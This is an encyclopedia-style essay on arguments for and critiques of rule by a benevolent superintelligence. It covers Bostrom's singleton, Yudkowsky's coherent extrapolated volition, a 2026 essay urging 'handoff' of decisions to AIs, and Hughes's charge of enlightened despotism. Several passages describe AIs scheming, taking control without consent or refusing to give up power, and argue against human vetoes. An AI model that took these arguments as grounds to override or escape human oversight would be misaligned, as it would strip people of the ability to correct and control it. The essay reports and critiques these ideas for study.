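# Critiques of rule by a benevolent superintelligence as technocratic utopia or secular religion

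## What a sovereign superintelligence is and who proposed it

A sovereign superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, that acts on its own judgment and holds final authority over world affairs. The idea comes mostly from a small circle of writers who came to fear in the early 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and so had to say what it should do instead. Some proposed that it look after the world, guided by what people would want if they understood their situation better. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford University, supplied most of the vocabulary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote the most detailed proposal for the machine's goal.

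Political theorists have called their proposal despotic, scholars of religion have called it a religion in disguise, AI ethics scholars have traced it back to eugenics, and skeptics inside the AI field object to putting so much power in one place. How well each criticism applies depends on the version of the proposal, because its proponents have described it in more than one way.

### Superintelligence, Friendly AI and singletons

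A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly all domains. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, have in mind cheap machines that could do almost all human work, including scientific research, and whose early versions might quickly build better ones. The definition covers only ability, so a superintelligence could be kind, murderous or indifferent.

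Yudkowsky coined the term "friendly AI" for superintelligent agents that reliably implement human values, according to the reference article *Friendly artificial intelligence*. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided building one into three problems: keeping its goal stable as it rewrites itself, choosing something nice for it to do, and designing the goal so that it doesn't kill everyone by accident. In his example of such an accident, researchers train an AI to make humans smile, and it covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces. He thought the third problem was the hardest. The proposal that critics discuss addresses only the second problem, and assumes the engineering has been solved.

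Bostrom's word "singleton" is about power. It means a single independent agent at the highest level of organization. Bostrom (2002) arrived at the idea in *Existential Risks* through an argument about evolution. If future minds can copy themselves almost instantly, those that spend resources on play or other hobbies will lose ground to those that spend none. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing the rest, but it would then lose ground to societies that didn't. So the protection may work only if there is a singleton. Bostrom wrote that a democratic world government could be one, and so could a friendly superintelligence.

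In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic both qualify, and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else might too. A singleton need not be a single mind, and its inhabitants could set its goals themselves. A superintelligent machine qualifies only if nobody else is strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans.

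### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted possible machines by how they take direction. Grace (2014) summarized the types in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue goals that may be very long-range. Grace suggested that much of the difference lies in oversight, meaning how much ongoing say humans have in what the machine does.

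Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* states the contrast more bluntly. Builders can succeed by making an AI so good that nobody ever wants to stop it, or by making one that people can stop and redirect when it goes wrong. The first strategy produces sovereigns. Human orders may still matter to a sovereign, but only as evidence of what humans want.

Bostrom thought the differences between the types were small. A genie that could understand the intention behind a command could usually predict the command, so it is unclear what anyone gains by making it wait for one. A sovereign could have the goal of doing whatever people would have ordered a genie to do. Bostrom also doubted that oracles and genies were clearly safer, since whoever controls one acquires enormous power.

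People have since used these terms for ordinary AI products too. Quillette (2024) classed ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's Custom GPTs, which users can link to actions, as genies. The labels fit how people use these products, though Bostrom was mainly classifying superintelligences.

A "sovereign" in his sense need not rule the world, either. Grace pointed out that an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would count as one. The critics object to a sovereign that is also a singleton, an AI that acts without waiting for anyone's commands and that nobody can overrule.

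### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that such a machine should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought better. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

Yudkowsky began with the gap between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, and holds that someone who knows where the diamond is and still gives Fred box A has not really helped him. Extrapolating a volition means using a model of someone's mind to work out what that person would choose under better conditions.

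These minds belong to every human alive when the machine starts (six billion when the proposal was written). The programmers' wishes carry no extra weight. Chimpanzees have no vote at first, though extrapolated humanity could decide to give them one.

The machine would model these people under four idealizations. First, they would know more, as in Fred's case. Second, they would think faster or better. For example, someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see an easier way after another week's thought. Third, they would be more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred, so the killing is not part of his volition. Fourth, they would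 have "grown up farther together", which means that the model includes people arguing with and influencing one another over time, instead of each one deciding alone. The procedure would also disregard any desire that Fred wanted it to disregard.

Yudkowsky offered three measures, which he admitted were makeshift, of how far to trust an extrapolation of a person's wishes. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self; at long distance, people would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. "Muddle" is how much the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone would not want a banana if given one but would complain bitterly if not given one.

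He did not want human beings to treat each other this way. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, that settles it, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thought that different precautions applied to machines. (Political theorists have since likened the whole procedure to telling people that they suffer from false consciousness.)

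### What happens when wishes conflict

The machine is designed to do nothing in most cases. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's idea, gives an example. The machine would prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but it would not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would still disagree about them however much they learned. If the calculation found no agreement on anything, even the paperclips, the designers should suspect they had picked a silly way of defining what people want.

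In the 2004 text, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong and clear wish among 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one among 60 percent. Yudkowsky also designed the scheme to require less consensus to prevent something than to bring something specific about. For example, if there were an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody now alive could follow, he saw little reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

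None of this gives a minority absolute protection. When a correspondent named Christian Rovner pressed him on this, Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80 percent of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He still declined to write in a bill of rights. He thought programmers who fix the outcome in advance have taken over the world themselves, and he expected that if he drew up ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated will would add a bill of rights on its own. Under his proposal, the programmers could not steer the outcome, but they could abandon the project or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He thought they must eventually set the machine irrevocably in motion.

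A worse version of the minority problem was found much later. Bostrom had proposed a "parliamentary model" for settling disputes between ethical theories, and the same model could let people's extrapolated wishes bargain with each other. If the bargaining fails, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with spotting a problem with this fallback. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the bargaining fails, everyone else faces at best a 99 percent chance of heaven (+1) and a 1 percent chance of hell (−100), which averages −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. So the 1 percent can demand the entire future in return for not doing harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough never to bargain with a random dictator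 as the fallback. He added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt in any case.

### A starting point or a place to live

By then Yudkowsky had been revising the idea for almost two decades. The first revision took two days. He had predicted that his essay would hold up until late June of 2004, but then noticed that he had confused two different things. He left the mistake in the final text and cheerfully announced that the essay was already obsolete. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also says that he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as it came out.

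Yudkowsky had confused CEV as an "initial dynamic" with CEV as a "Nice Place to Live". An initial dynamic is the process that the machine runs first, to find out what humanity would want to come next and then be replaced by it. His list of possible successors includes another superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution and a god. The successor need not extrapolate anybody's wishes. A Nice Place to Live is the lasting order that people inhabit afterward. He imagined this as a small set of background rules, few enough for people to learn them all, that would not try to optimize the details of individual lives.

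The distinction also changed the mechanism. He now assigned the rules about caution and about weighing strong wishes against weak ones to the Nice Place to Live. They might appear in the initial dynamic only if they didn't make that dynamic too hard to change, because a world required to compromise on everything could hardly ever vote to end that requirement. He thought a sufficiently strong win might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

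Much of the argument over the word "ruler" depends on whether CEV is a one-time process or a lasting order. A process that asks humanity one question and then hands control to whatever the answer specifies looks more like a constitutional convention than a king, although the delegates are computer models of people and the real people never ratify the result. A lasting order that binds everyone looks like a government, even if a light one. Yudkowsky's guess fell in between: the best solution he could then imagine was to live under CEV for a while, as emergency first aid for civilization, until people had grown wise enough for their direct votes to take over. This would be a regency, for which he set no end date.

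Yudkowsky kept the idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) but deferred its use. On Arbital, he describes CEV as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence, suitable only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give a machine so complicated a goal. He considers it a candidate for their second AI and thinks the first should probably carry out some limited task.

### Ruler, law of nature or instrument

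These texts describe the machine in three different ways, sometimes as a ruler. Bostrom's word "sovereign" suggests a ruler, as does his singleton's control over taxes, territory and potential rivals. Yudkowsky also accepted that CEV might coerce people who objected to it.

In other accounts it is closer to a law of nature. Bostrom wrote that a machine singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. Yudkowsky wanted the rules of his Nice Place to Live to resemble the behavior of Nature instead of legal regulations. He named aging and death as a background rule of the present world, and one he would abolish. People live with rules of this kind rather than obeying them or petitioning to change them.

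In some proposals, the machine is an instrument. Yudkowsky saw one advantage of CEV as being that humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god. In his account, CEV's job was to "shut up and help". It would have no moral authority, and nobody would have to change their opinions to match it.

Critics often think of a sovereign superintelligence as a ruler, while defenders often think of it as an instrument that only carries out what humanity wants. A political theorist might therefore ask how the machine's subjects could dismiss it, a question that a defender may find slightly absurd. Both sides can quote the founding texts to support their view.

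The criticisms also have different targets. Some are about how the machine would get its power: who would build it, with whose consent, and whether its builders would have to seize control of the world along the way. Others are about what it would be like to live under the machine, however it came to power. The rest are about the believers and why they came to expect such a machine.

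## The case for letting a superintelligence govern

People who would give a superintelligence final authority over the world have offered several reasons, and someone could accept one and reject the rest. For example, someone could think the world needs a single authority without trusting a machine in that role, or trust a machine's moral advice without wanting it to run anything. Bostrom and a few others gave most of these reasons in the 2000s, often in a page or two. In June 2026 the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, combined several of them in a long essay that is the fullest recent defense of the idea.

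### Dangers that need a single authority

Bostrom's case for a singleton starts from problems that rival powers create for each other. Both sides in an arms race might prefer to stop, but neither can safely stop alone. Bostrom thought races to build future weapons could end in human extinction and would be costly even without a war. He also worried about a race to colonize space. In a model of such a race by the economist Robin Hanson, the competitors burn up the resources they are competing for. Bostrom wrote that such problems "may be unsolvable" while the world contains many independent powers. A singleton could solve them because nobody would be strong enough to defy it.

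Bostrom and colleagues added the danger that superintelligent research might turn up a "doomsday device" that is easy to build once invented. Governments can deter each other, but they can't deter every small group that might want to end the world, and stopping all of them could require extreme and novel forms of surveillance and restraint. They concluded that the world needs some way to stabilize itself if catastrophe would otherwise follow. They listed a singleton as one option, alongside intensive global surveillance and the strict suppression of dangerous knowledge.

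Even if all of this is right, a democratic world government would be enough. Arguing for rule by a machine requires another premise, such as that human institutions are too slow. Bostrom and colleagues come close to this premise when they say that events might move so fast that someone would have to impose global arrangements much more quickly than countries can negotiate a treaty. But they also accept the alternative of slowing AI development until human institutions can keep up.

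Independent powers might also get better at keeping promises. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a future in which AI helps rivals bind themselves to power-sharing deals and helps third parties enforce them. If that is feasible, some of the problems on Bostrom's list may be solvable without a singleton.

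Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton has a drawback. When a single country adopts a ruinous system, its neighbors overtake it, some of its people leave, and it can copy better-run countries. A world under a bad singleton would have no neighbors, and nobody could leave. The coordination argument therefore depends on how the risk of catastrophe among rivals compares with the risk of a bad ruler who has no rivals, and Bostrom did not quantify either. The argument is much stronger if there is some reason to expect the ruler to be good.

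### Why power might not corrupt a machine

In a 2007 reply to critics of CEV, written for the Singularity Institute, Michael Anissimov argued that a machine could be immune to the corrupting effect of power. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, quotes the passage as an example of thinking he rejects. Anissimov granted that power corrupts people, but he attributed this to evolution. People in power benefited from rewarding allies and punishing enemies, so humans evolved an instinct to do so without conscious calculation. A machine has no such ancestry, so it can be immune if its designers make it "entirely without selfish motivations". If so, the history of human tyrants would be a poor guide to how it would rule.

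Sotala (2007), in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, applied the same reasoning to the worry that a machine would resent serving people. Sotala argued that humans resent control because people who lived under it tended to have fewer children. A machine whose main motive is friendliness need not mind that humans gave it that motive, just as a mother doesn't want to be rid of her love for her children even though she was born with it.

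A superintelligence's good character also has to last, and Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would. A true friend wants to remain your friend. Similarly, a machine whose top goal is X would not turn itself into one whose top goal is Y, because that would make X less likely. Bostrom limited the argument to minds with a definite top goal, which he thought people often lack, so he recommended building superintelligence with one.

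Anissimov dealt with one cause of corruption, and there may be others. When a similar argument appeared online, the commenter Phil Goetz asked whether power corrupts because of humans' peculiar evolutionary history or because of more general facts about games and evolution. Under the general explanation, power might corrupt even a ruler with purely generous aims, who has to stay in power to achieve them and can do so by rewarding allies and punishing enemies. A machine could arrive at the same behavior by calculation. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence could thwart any attempt to interfere with its top goal, which is reassuring only if the goal is right.

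Anissimov's claim is also about what designers could build, and they might build something else. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence's creators might make it serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. He also thought artificial minds might avoid some human errors but be more prone to others that "not even the most hapless human would make".

### Deferring to a better thinker

The argument from deference is that a superintelligence would be wrong less often than people are. Bostrom wrote that insofar as ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than humans. He thought it would also be better at predicting the effects of policies. People who weren't sure how to value an outcome could ask it to extrapolate their judgment, and CEV, a later proposal, would do something similar for all of humanity.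 *Superintelligence* contains a general rule, which the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarizes, that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones.

Bostrom and colleagues considered how a superintelligence might change politics. Taking part in politics can bring useful information into decisions and make sure that people's interests count, and some think it is good in itself. A superintelligence might already have the information and might predict people's preferences without asking them to vote. That would leave only the intrinsic value of taking part, and they raise the possibility that even this would come to seem "quaint and perverse" once people could see that their taking part only made things worse.

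Bostrom's qualifier "insofar as" matters a great deal. If two people disagree about whether it is good to create extra happy people because they care about different things, and neither has made a mistake, more intelligence won't settle their disagreement.

Deferring to someone's beliefs is also different from giving them power. A patient can believe everything a doctor says and still decide whether to have the operation. An oracle, which only answers questions, would be enough for this kind of deference. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, propose something weaker, which they call epistemic heed. People would use their own reason as much as possible and take account of what the superintelligence says whenever they can. This is meant to protect phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which people might lose if they stopped using it.

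It might also be hard to tell whether deference was going well. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If a superintelligence had that skill, people would find its moral advice convincing whether or not it was right.

### The 2026 case for handoff

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, a change he calls handoff. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He doesn't insist that a single AI make all these decisions. On a Forethought podcast, he and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed an elected "President Claude" (after Anthropic's AI model), votes for AIs, and decisions gradually passing to AIs.

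His main reasons are virtue, competence and speed. Blind evolution gave humans only a limited degree of each virtue, while developers can aim directly at making an AI compassionate or honorable. He thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. He writes that Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but that if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. He also expects AIs to become far more capable and the decisions to get harder. Someone will have to divide up the resources of space without wasting them on competition, and guard against small groups that could threaten whole civilizations. Some threats may develop faster than any human can decide how to respond.

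He would hand control only to AIs that do moral philosophy and change their values when they find good arguments, because an AI that preserved present-day values would also preserve their mistakes. Nearly all past societies made serious moral mistakes, and he thinks it would be suspicious if this one were an exception. He suggests that people now neglect the suffering of wild animals and may come to neglect digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. He argues that the values of the far future will seem alien in any case unless someone locks in today's values, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society.

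He bases this on a comparison of three possible futures. In an optimal world, the right values guide everything. In a compromise world, a mix of reasonable moral views does. In an unguided world, which he expects if humans stay in charge, nobody aims at the good in any organized way. He guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the optimal one, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On those figures, human control would lose more than 99 percent of the future's potential value.

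He bases such steep drops partly on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and how well off they should be. A future that is ideal on one theory can be almost worthless on another, or even bad. But that is also a reason to fear handoff, because an AI that optimized the universe for the wrong theory would do so more thoroughly than people and would also lose nearly everything of value.

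Many readers will prefer to keep humans in charge, with AIs as advisers. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this as a temporary stage. In the long run, he thinks, a human veto would be like letting a novice overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and people would ignore the most important advice because it would be what they least wanted to hear. His point about ignored advice seems right, but the chess comparison is weaker because population ethics has no agreed standard like the one that decides who wins a chess game.

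### Six conditions for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want to hand over power yet. He sets six conditions, which the AIs should meet first:

1. Alignment. There is strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming, either because they behave well in important situations where they could misbehave, or because researchers can read their motives from their internal workings.
2. Philosophical aptitude. They really want to find moral truths and sometimes hold moral views that people don't. Surveys of professional philosophers and special benchmarks could test this.
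3. No lock-in. They are willing to revise their values in response to new evidence.
4. Coherence. Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
5. Intelligence. They are capable enough for the decisions in question, and immensely more capable than humans before they take over most decisions.
6. Testing. They have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then served for a time as advisers on high-stakes decisions.

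He says that current AIs lack coherence. If so, Bostrom's argument that a friendly machine will stay friendly doesn't yet apply to them, because it assumes the machine has a definite and lasting goal.

The first two conditions are in some tension. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader asked what happens if true morality turns out to differ greatly from human values. An AI aligned with human values would have no reason to adopt the true morality, while an AI that did adopt it would have a motive to take control without anyone's consent. The essay leaves some room for both conditions to hold, because it mostly treats alignment as a broadly moral outlook without hidden motives. But an AI could fit that definition and still want to do things that nearly everybody would hate.

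He also thinks an early handoff should be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. Another reader had an AI write a critique of the essay and posted it. One of its points was that no legal process could make vastly more intelligent AIs give up power once they controlled the infrastructure.

### Votes for digital minds

Bentham's Bulldog thinks handoff could come about through ordinary liberal principles, even though it sounds undemocratic. If digital minds can be happy or miserable, a liberal society should give them economic and political rights. They might then become so numerous that their votes would decide nearly everything. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but tells readers not to take the number too literally. Humans could then stay in control only by denying almost everyone else a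 vote. As a compromise, he would let humans keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

Some years earlier, Bostrom and colleagues had identified a problem with giving digital minds the vote. A digital voter can copy itself, and the copies may all vote the same way. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. One possible fix they mention is to require anyone who creates a new voter to split their own vote with it. Digital minds would then gain no voting power by copying themselves, and the liberal route would lead to handoff much more slowly, if at all.

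The liberal route also fits badly with the six conditions. Liberal societies don't make adults pass a philosophy exam before voting. If digital minds deserve the vote because their lives can go well or badly, then foolish and selfish ones deserve it too, and the wise ones may not govern. If only wise and well-tested AIs may vote, their claim rests on competence and needs a different defense. Bentham's Bulldog points out, though, that few people object to denying children the vote.

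One commenter doubted that humans would notice any difference between a single AI despot and "a 99%-silicon demos", an electorate almost entirely of machines. Another replied that one person's influence is already close to zero in any large democracy, so the main advantage of democracy over dictatorship is that it governs better. Others feared that states and companies would mass-produce AIs to vote in their interests.

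### A parliament of moral theories

Once in charge, reflective AIs would follow the moral truth if there is one. If there isn't, Bentham's Bulldog wants them to decide like a parliament of moral theories, with each theory's seats in proportion to the share of humans who would hold it after ideal reflection. In his example, 50 percent of humans would be totalists, who want the greatest total welfare. 30 percent would hold a person-affecting view, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. The other 20 percent would be critical-level theorists, who think an extra life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level.

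He gives no example of a question for this parliament, so suppose the AIs must choose between two plans for settling a distant galaxy, neither of which affects anyone now alive. Plan A creates 1,000 billion people with a welfare of 2 each, on a scale where any life above zero is worth living. Plan B creates 100 billion people with a welfare of 10 each. The critical level is 5.

Totalists multiply the number of people by each person's welfare, so they score A at 2,000 and B at 1,000 and vote for A. Critical-level theorists first subtract 5 from each person's welfare. They score A at 1,000 × (2 − 5) = −3,000 and B at 100 × (10 − 5) = 500, so they vote for B and think A is much worse than leaving the galaxy empty. The person-affecting members see no reason to create either population, so they abstain. A wins 50 votes to 20.

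A simple vote ignores how much each side cares, though. If the AIs instead multiply each theory's score by its share of the seats and add the results, A gets 0.5 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 400 and B gets 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 500 = 600, so B wins. But this sum treats a totalist's unit of value as equal to a critical-level theorist's, and neither theory provides a way to convert between them. If critical-level units count for a fifth as much, A wins again, by 880 to 520. The AI-written critique in the comments on Forethought's newsletter made the general point that there is no neutral metric for averaging these theories. The members could also bargain, as in Bostrom's parliamentary model. Critical-level theorists might win over the abstainers by promising to help them on some question about living people, and the vote on A and B would then be a 50–50 tie.

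So the same parliament can approve either plan, or neither, depending on its rules, which the essay doesn't specify. The seat shares are uncertain too. The 50, 30 and 20 are supposed to follow from what people would believe after ideal reflection, not from anyone's choice. Since nobody has reflected ideally, the AIs would have to estimate the shares, and someone would have to tell them what counts as ideal reflection. Small errors could matter, since A would win the original weighted count by 650 to 625 if 5 percent of the seats moved from critical-level theorists to totalists. Only human views earn seats, which is odd because the essay recommends votes for digital minds.

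One commenter doubted that anyone has the data for such an estimate, saying that people keep explaining the commenter's own vote for Brexit and are always wrong. A superintelligence could process any amount of information about people's values, but much of the information it would need may never have existed.

### Checking an AI's character and judgment

Under any argument for machine rule, people have to be able to tell a good AI from one that only seems good. Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic that they will. He writes that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead, and he expects them to find out fairly soon after advanced AI arrives. One of his reasons is that techniques for understanding AIs are improving. Another is that a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, so people still alive in the far future will know that theirs was aligned.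 That may be true, but their survival can't help anyone decide when to hand over power, because it is evidence of alignment only after the AI has had the chance to kill them.

Moral judgment is even harder to check, because nobody has a list of correct answers to compare it with. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a sequel to the essay, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He describes two ways to build them.

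One is an escalating ladder, in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the conclusions the philosophers favor. Developers use the grades to produce better AIs, which then grade the next generation, and the process repeats. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to write, which is plausible for humans but might stop being true as the AIs advance. He admits that the ladder might not lead to the truth, because an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers and never agree. On the Forethought podcast, Moorhouse doubted that having AIs repeatedly evaluate each other would work well enough. The two also discussed the danger that people would select against moral conclusions that seemed weird to them and so lock in something mediocre.

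In the other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust that one on ethics. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan, but concedes that the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about morality, where having the right intuitions to begin with might matter more. Both plans also test only whether an AI knows what is right, so an AI that doesn't care about doing right could still pass.

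Another commenter asked how anyone could trust the moral reasoning of something that has no body and doesn't risk extinction. Bentham's Bulldog replied that he was claiming only that people should hand off if they have guarantees. Elsewhere he is less strict, writing that even if no AI ever solves ethics, he would expect an upgraded Claude to make better high-stakes decisions than humans do. If he is right, the AIs don't need to be superhuman philosophers, and the case for handoff depends mostly on whether anyone can verify that they mean well.

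## Why political theorists call it enlightened despotism and domination

The case for machine rule depends heavily on the machine meaning well, but some critics would object even if it did. James Hughes, a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind), argued in 2010 that rule by Friendly AI revives the eighteenth-century hope for an enlightened despot. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even the kindest superintelligence would be humanity's master. Hughes mostly attacks the claim to know what people really want, while Sparrow would object to the machine's power even if it knew exactly what they wanted.

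### Enlightened despots

Hughes traces Friendly AI to an old disagreement over who knows what is good for people. John Stuart Mill held that individuals generally know how to pursue their own interests better than anyone else, so a society that leaves them free will become richer and more intelligent. Many Enlightenment philosophers had less faith in the public. Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than 200 rats of his own species. Others rejected the divine right of kings but hoped for a king who would rule in his people's interests. One of Hughes's examples is Joseph II of Austria, who abolished serfdom and restricted the power of the Catholic Church. Working through one monarch seemed far simpler than converting millions of peasants, who would find it easier to be reasonable once the monarch had reorganized society.

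Hughes says the benevolent excuse for authoritarian rule has always been that rulers understand people's needs better than the people do. Rulers once credited this understanding to their own wisdom or to spiritual guidance. After the Enlightenment they could credit it to reason and progress, and colonial empires and scientific dictatorships used the same argument to justify their rule. Hughes sees H. G. Wells's 1933 book *The Shape of Things to Come* as a forerunner of transhumanist thinking. In the book, a world government of experts takes over after a global war, stamps out religion, promotes science, and rules benevolently for a hundred years until people overthrow it and the state withers away.

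Yudkowsky's AI would be the next ruler in this line. He thinks bias badly distorts human reasoning and that an AI able to read and rewrite its own code could do much better. Hughes takes him to conclude that people should give up governing themselves through debate. Hughes also quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that raising a hundred million dollars is "vastly easier" than pushing through a global political change, a calculation much like that of a reformer who courted one king instead of a nation of peasants.

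Hughes is gentler with Bostrom, whose singleton could be a democratic world government. He is less fair to Anissimov. He quotes, with evident sarcasm, Anissimov's argument that power need not corrupt a machine, but never explains what is wrong with it. Hughes's history shows that many rulers have wrongly claimed to know what their people needed, but it offers much less evidence about whether power would corrupt a machine as it does human despots.

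Hughes also cites a survey to suggest that doubts about democracy are common among transhumanists. In 2005 and 2007 the World Transhumanist Association asked its members whether multi-party democracies with civil liberties are the best of the existing political orders, and a third of those who answered did not say yes. The question explicitly allowed for better systems in the future, so members who expected them could still say yes. But Hughes doesn't report how many said no and how many were unsure, or how the general public would have answered. The survey also provides little evidence about support for machine rule. The two doubters he quotes, the transhumanist Max More and the billionaire Peter Thiel, are libertarians who criticize all forms of government, and he acknowledges that neither has ever advocated enlightened despotism.

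### Whether CEV is a doctrine of false consciousness

Hughes's sharpest charge is against CEV, which he compares to the Marxist-Leninist doctrine of "false consciousness". That doctrine holds that workers are mistaken about their own interests, and that the party knows their true will and acts on it for them.

Hughes's main evidence is Yudkowsky's answer to a reader who asked what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV. In the lines Hughes quotes, Yudkowsky calls it silly to argue with your own extrapolated volition, and also "dangerous and harmful", because you would be opposing the place you would otherwise have gone. Hughes ends the quotation there, with an ellipsis. In the rest of the sentence, Yudkowsky accuses such a person of rationalizing against a good answer, which doesn't help his case. His next paragraph is a better defense, because he lists innocent reasons for disagreeing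 with humanity's CEV, such as that your own extrapolated volition disagrees with it too, or that the extrapolation is wrong. He also denies the machine any moral authority there, writing that he has to make his own decisions so that someday he can "grow up and vote".

A party that claims to know the workers' true will wants them to come round to it, whereas the passage does not demand assent, and Yudkowsky wanted his machine to keep quiet. He guessed that it would hurt people if the machine argued with them, or even showed them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies and might start asking the machine instead. Hughes calls life under CEV "tutelage", although the machine would not teach people anything. A citizen might well prefer the party, because people can catch a ruler's mistakes when it gives reasons, and they lose that chance if it acts on their supposed wishes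 in silence.

The comparison also fails because a revolutionary party gives extra weight to the wishes of those who have already seen the truth, whereas Yudkowsky strongly disliked weighting people by wisdom. When a correspondent, Samantha Atkins, suggested that a few rare people might have the best vision for humanity, he replied that such weighting "smacks of disenfranchisement". He argued that programmers who wrote their own criteria for wisdom into the machine would be taking over the world by proxy. He also wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a man's volition while the man protests.

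Hughes is still right about the central point, that under CEV a machine could override what people say they want based on its calculation of what they would want. Yudkowsky did expect a gradual switch to direct voting, but votes would decide matters only once people's decisions no longer clashed with their extrapolated volitions. Because the machine calculates those volitions, it would in practice determine when people were ready for direct voting.

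Yudkowsky could answer that CEV is only an initial dynamic, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace. In his text the successor might be a legislature or a constitution, so permanent machine rule is only one possibility. This corrects Hughes's claim that Yudkowsky expects the first super-AI to be the last form of government humans will ever know. Hughes took his description of CEV from Sotala's summary, in which the AI goes on steering humanity toward a future that fulfills everyone's volitions.

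But despotism doesn't have to be permanent, and several of the despotisms in Hughes's account were supposed to be temporary. Wells's world government withers away, and defenders of colonialism said the colonized would govern themselves after a period of tutelage. People under such a regime want to know who decides when it ends. Under CEV, that decision comes from the output of a model of humanity, and no living person votes on the successor. Reading CEV as an initial dynamic therefore answers the charge that it would last forever, but barely addresses Hughes's complaint about the first step.

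Hughes would rather use the technology to strengthen democracy. He expects cognitive enhancement and assistive AI to do this by helping ordinary citizens understand and pursue their own interests. He objects to enlightened despotism because he thinks democracy can still work, and he admits that he too would find despotism tempting if he could convince himself that it was the only way forward.

Dale Carrico had already made a harsher version of the charge in *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008), which attacked "superlative" talk that promises technology will transform the human condition. He listed six anti-democratic tendencies, including warnings about human extinction that give people an excuse to bypass democratic politics, and contempt for majority opinion that leads to rule by a self-appointed elite. One commenter replied that any warning can serve as such an excuse,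 including warnings about global warming, and asked him to name transhumanists who had advocated bypassing democracy. Carrico names none in the post. Hughes's quotation about the hundred million dollars is closer to an example, though it is about where to spend effort and does not call for abolishing elections.

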